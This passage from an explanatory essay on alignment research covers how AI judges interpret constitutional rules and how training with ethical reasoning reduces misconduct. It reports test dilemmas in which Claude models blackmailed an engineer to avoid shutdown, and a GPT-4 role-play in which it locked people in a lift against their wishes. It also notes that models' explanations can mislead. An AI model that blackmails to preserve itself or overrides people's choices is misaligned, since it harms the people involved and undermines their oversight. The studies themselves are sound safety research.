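Legal systems have dealt with this problem for centuries, and *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) borrows some of their remedies. It opens with a conversation in which GPT-4 played a robot lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's Three Laws, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. A couple wanted to go down to the lobby, apparently unaware that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their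 safety, but later let them out, reasoning that keeping them there might do more harm than good.

For their main experiments, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution, an older list of standalone principles. Five openly available models judged whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the judges were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. For two of those, including a rule that answers must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they were not unanimous in more than 85 per cent. If each judge had decided by tossing a coin, the figure would be about 94 per cent.

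Some of this disagreement may be about whether a rule applies. For example, it is hard to say whether help with a spreadsheet indicates a desire solely for humanity's benefit. But the same uncertainty arises in training, because developers who use this kind of constitution have a model judge answers against a randomly chosen principle and then train on its judgements.

He and colleagues next wrote twelve instructions for the judges on interpreting the rules, based on principles that courts use. One told the judge to read a rule narrowly, by its text, and another to read it broadly, by its purpose, much as people did in the experiments on vehicles in the park. Without any instruction, all five models leaned towards broad readings on average, but this varied by rule. They read a rule about minimising existential risks broadly, and most read a rule about avoiding toxicity and racism more narrowly.

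The researchers tested the instructions on the five rules that had divided the judges most, using 5,000 conversations. For each rule, the judges disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no instruction. Almost any instruction reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

This is fairly direct evidence that written higher-order guidance can change how models apply a rule. However, the evidence is about agreement between judges, who can agree on a bad reading. An instruction to pick whichever reading comes first in the alphabet might produce more agreement than any of the twelve instructions. The narrow and broad instructions also sometimes lead to opposite verdicts on the same conversation, so somebody needs a reason other than agreement to choose between them.

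He and colleagues also tried rewriting the rules. A model proposed new wordings, and another model judged conversations under each of the twelve instructions in turn. The measure of disagreement was entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of the twelve readings that give a particular verdict. *H* is 0 when all twelve agree, about 0.41 when one differs from the rest, and 1 when they split evenly.

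| Original rule: an answer must | Revised rule: an answer must | *H* before | *H* after |
|---|---|---|---|
| minimise overall threats to humanity | prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | not infringe on them | 0.345 | 0.096 |

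The improvement is large, but the second row shows that a revision can achieve it partly by requiring less. A cake recipe doesn't oppose torture, so the readings can differ over whether it breaks the original rule, but it plainly doesn't promote torture, so it passes the revised one. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change of meaning in the revisions that He and colleagues selected, but the researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that a revision preserves what the rule's author intended.

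A developer could remove the ambiguity in "happiness" the same way. If the rule became "increase pleasant feeling", every judge would probably approve of the lasting dream, because the new wording selects A. If it became "increase how far people endorse their lives", the judges would reject the dream but disagree about the staged life, which the person endorses only because they don't know it is staged.

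### Teaching the reasons

Even a clear principle is useful only if the model acts on it in situations unlike its training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic on older Claude models, using fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time, averaged over three kinds of misconduct. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, which lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. They then made new examples by asking a model to think carefully about ethics and its own uncertainty as it responded, and removed that request before training. The AI in these examples also resisted the temptation, but more often explained why. Training on them lowered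 the rate to about 3 per cent, and a larger set lowered it to about 1 per cent.

Both sets of examples showed the right behaviour. The difference may be that behaviour alone fits at least two rules, "don't take the bait in stories like this" and "don't harm people to get what you want", and the reasons in one set point towards the second. If so, the reasons help a language model tell the two rules apart, roughly as a picture of a coin away from the wall helped the CoinRun agent tell the coin from the wall. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim to know the mechanism, though, and the examples with reasons may have been better in other ways.

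A third set of examples, in which an AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, was much less like the tests. Training on these examples worked equally well with about 1/28 as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. The constitution contributed to this result, because Claude had rewritten each piece of advice after being given the relevant part of the document. When the researchers left out that step, the model misbehaved 19 per cent of the time.

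They also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, neither of which described the test situations. With enough of this material, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In separate experiments, the benefit of training on documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards.

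Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) was less encouraging. Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues were reporting the methods that worked best among many they had tried, and they too found that training on near-copies of a test could improve results on that test and little else. They also found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so the models had not fully adopted what they were taught.

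For concept extrapolation, the larger limitation is that the tests had agreed answers, such as that blackmail is wrong. The model had to apply a familiar value in an unfamiliar setting, which is closer to the coin problem than to the choice between A and B. The results give some reason to expect that a model could learn a principle for extending concepts from an explanation of it, but they don't test that.

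Researchers could test this directly with the same methods. They could train two copies of a model on ordinary stories about happiness, in which pleasant feeling and endorsement always occur together. They would also train one copy on documents explaining that when the features of a concept no longer occur together, people want to keep the one they would still endorse if they knew all the facts. The other copy's documents would say that people want to keep the one they can feel. Both sets of documents would use examples such as honour and friendship, and never mention happiness.

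The researchers would then ask both copies about the dream and the staged life. Each copy's correct answer would be the one its principle implies, so the researchers wouldn't need to know what happiness is. The first should reject both options for someone who would refuse them if fully informed, and the second should accept both. A copy that rejected the dream but accepted the staged life would have learned something narrower than the principle it read.

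The researchers would have to judge the copies by their choices over many such cases, since the copies' explanations might be misleading. A model could cite the principle from its documents and still have chosen for some other reason. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent model, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.
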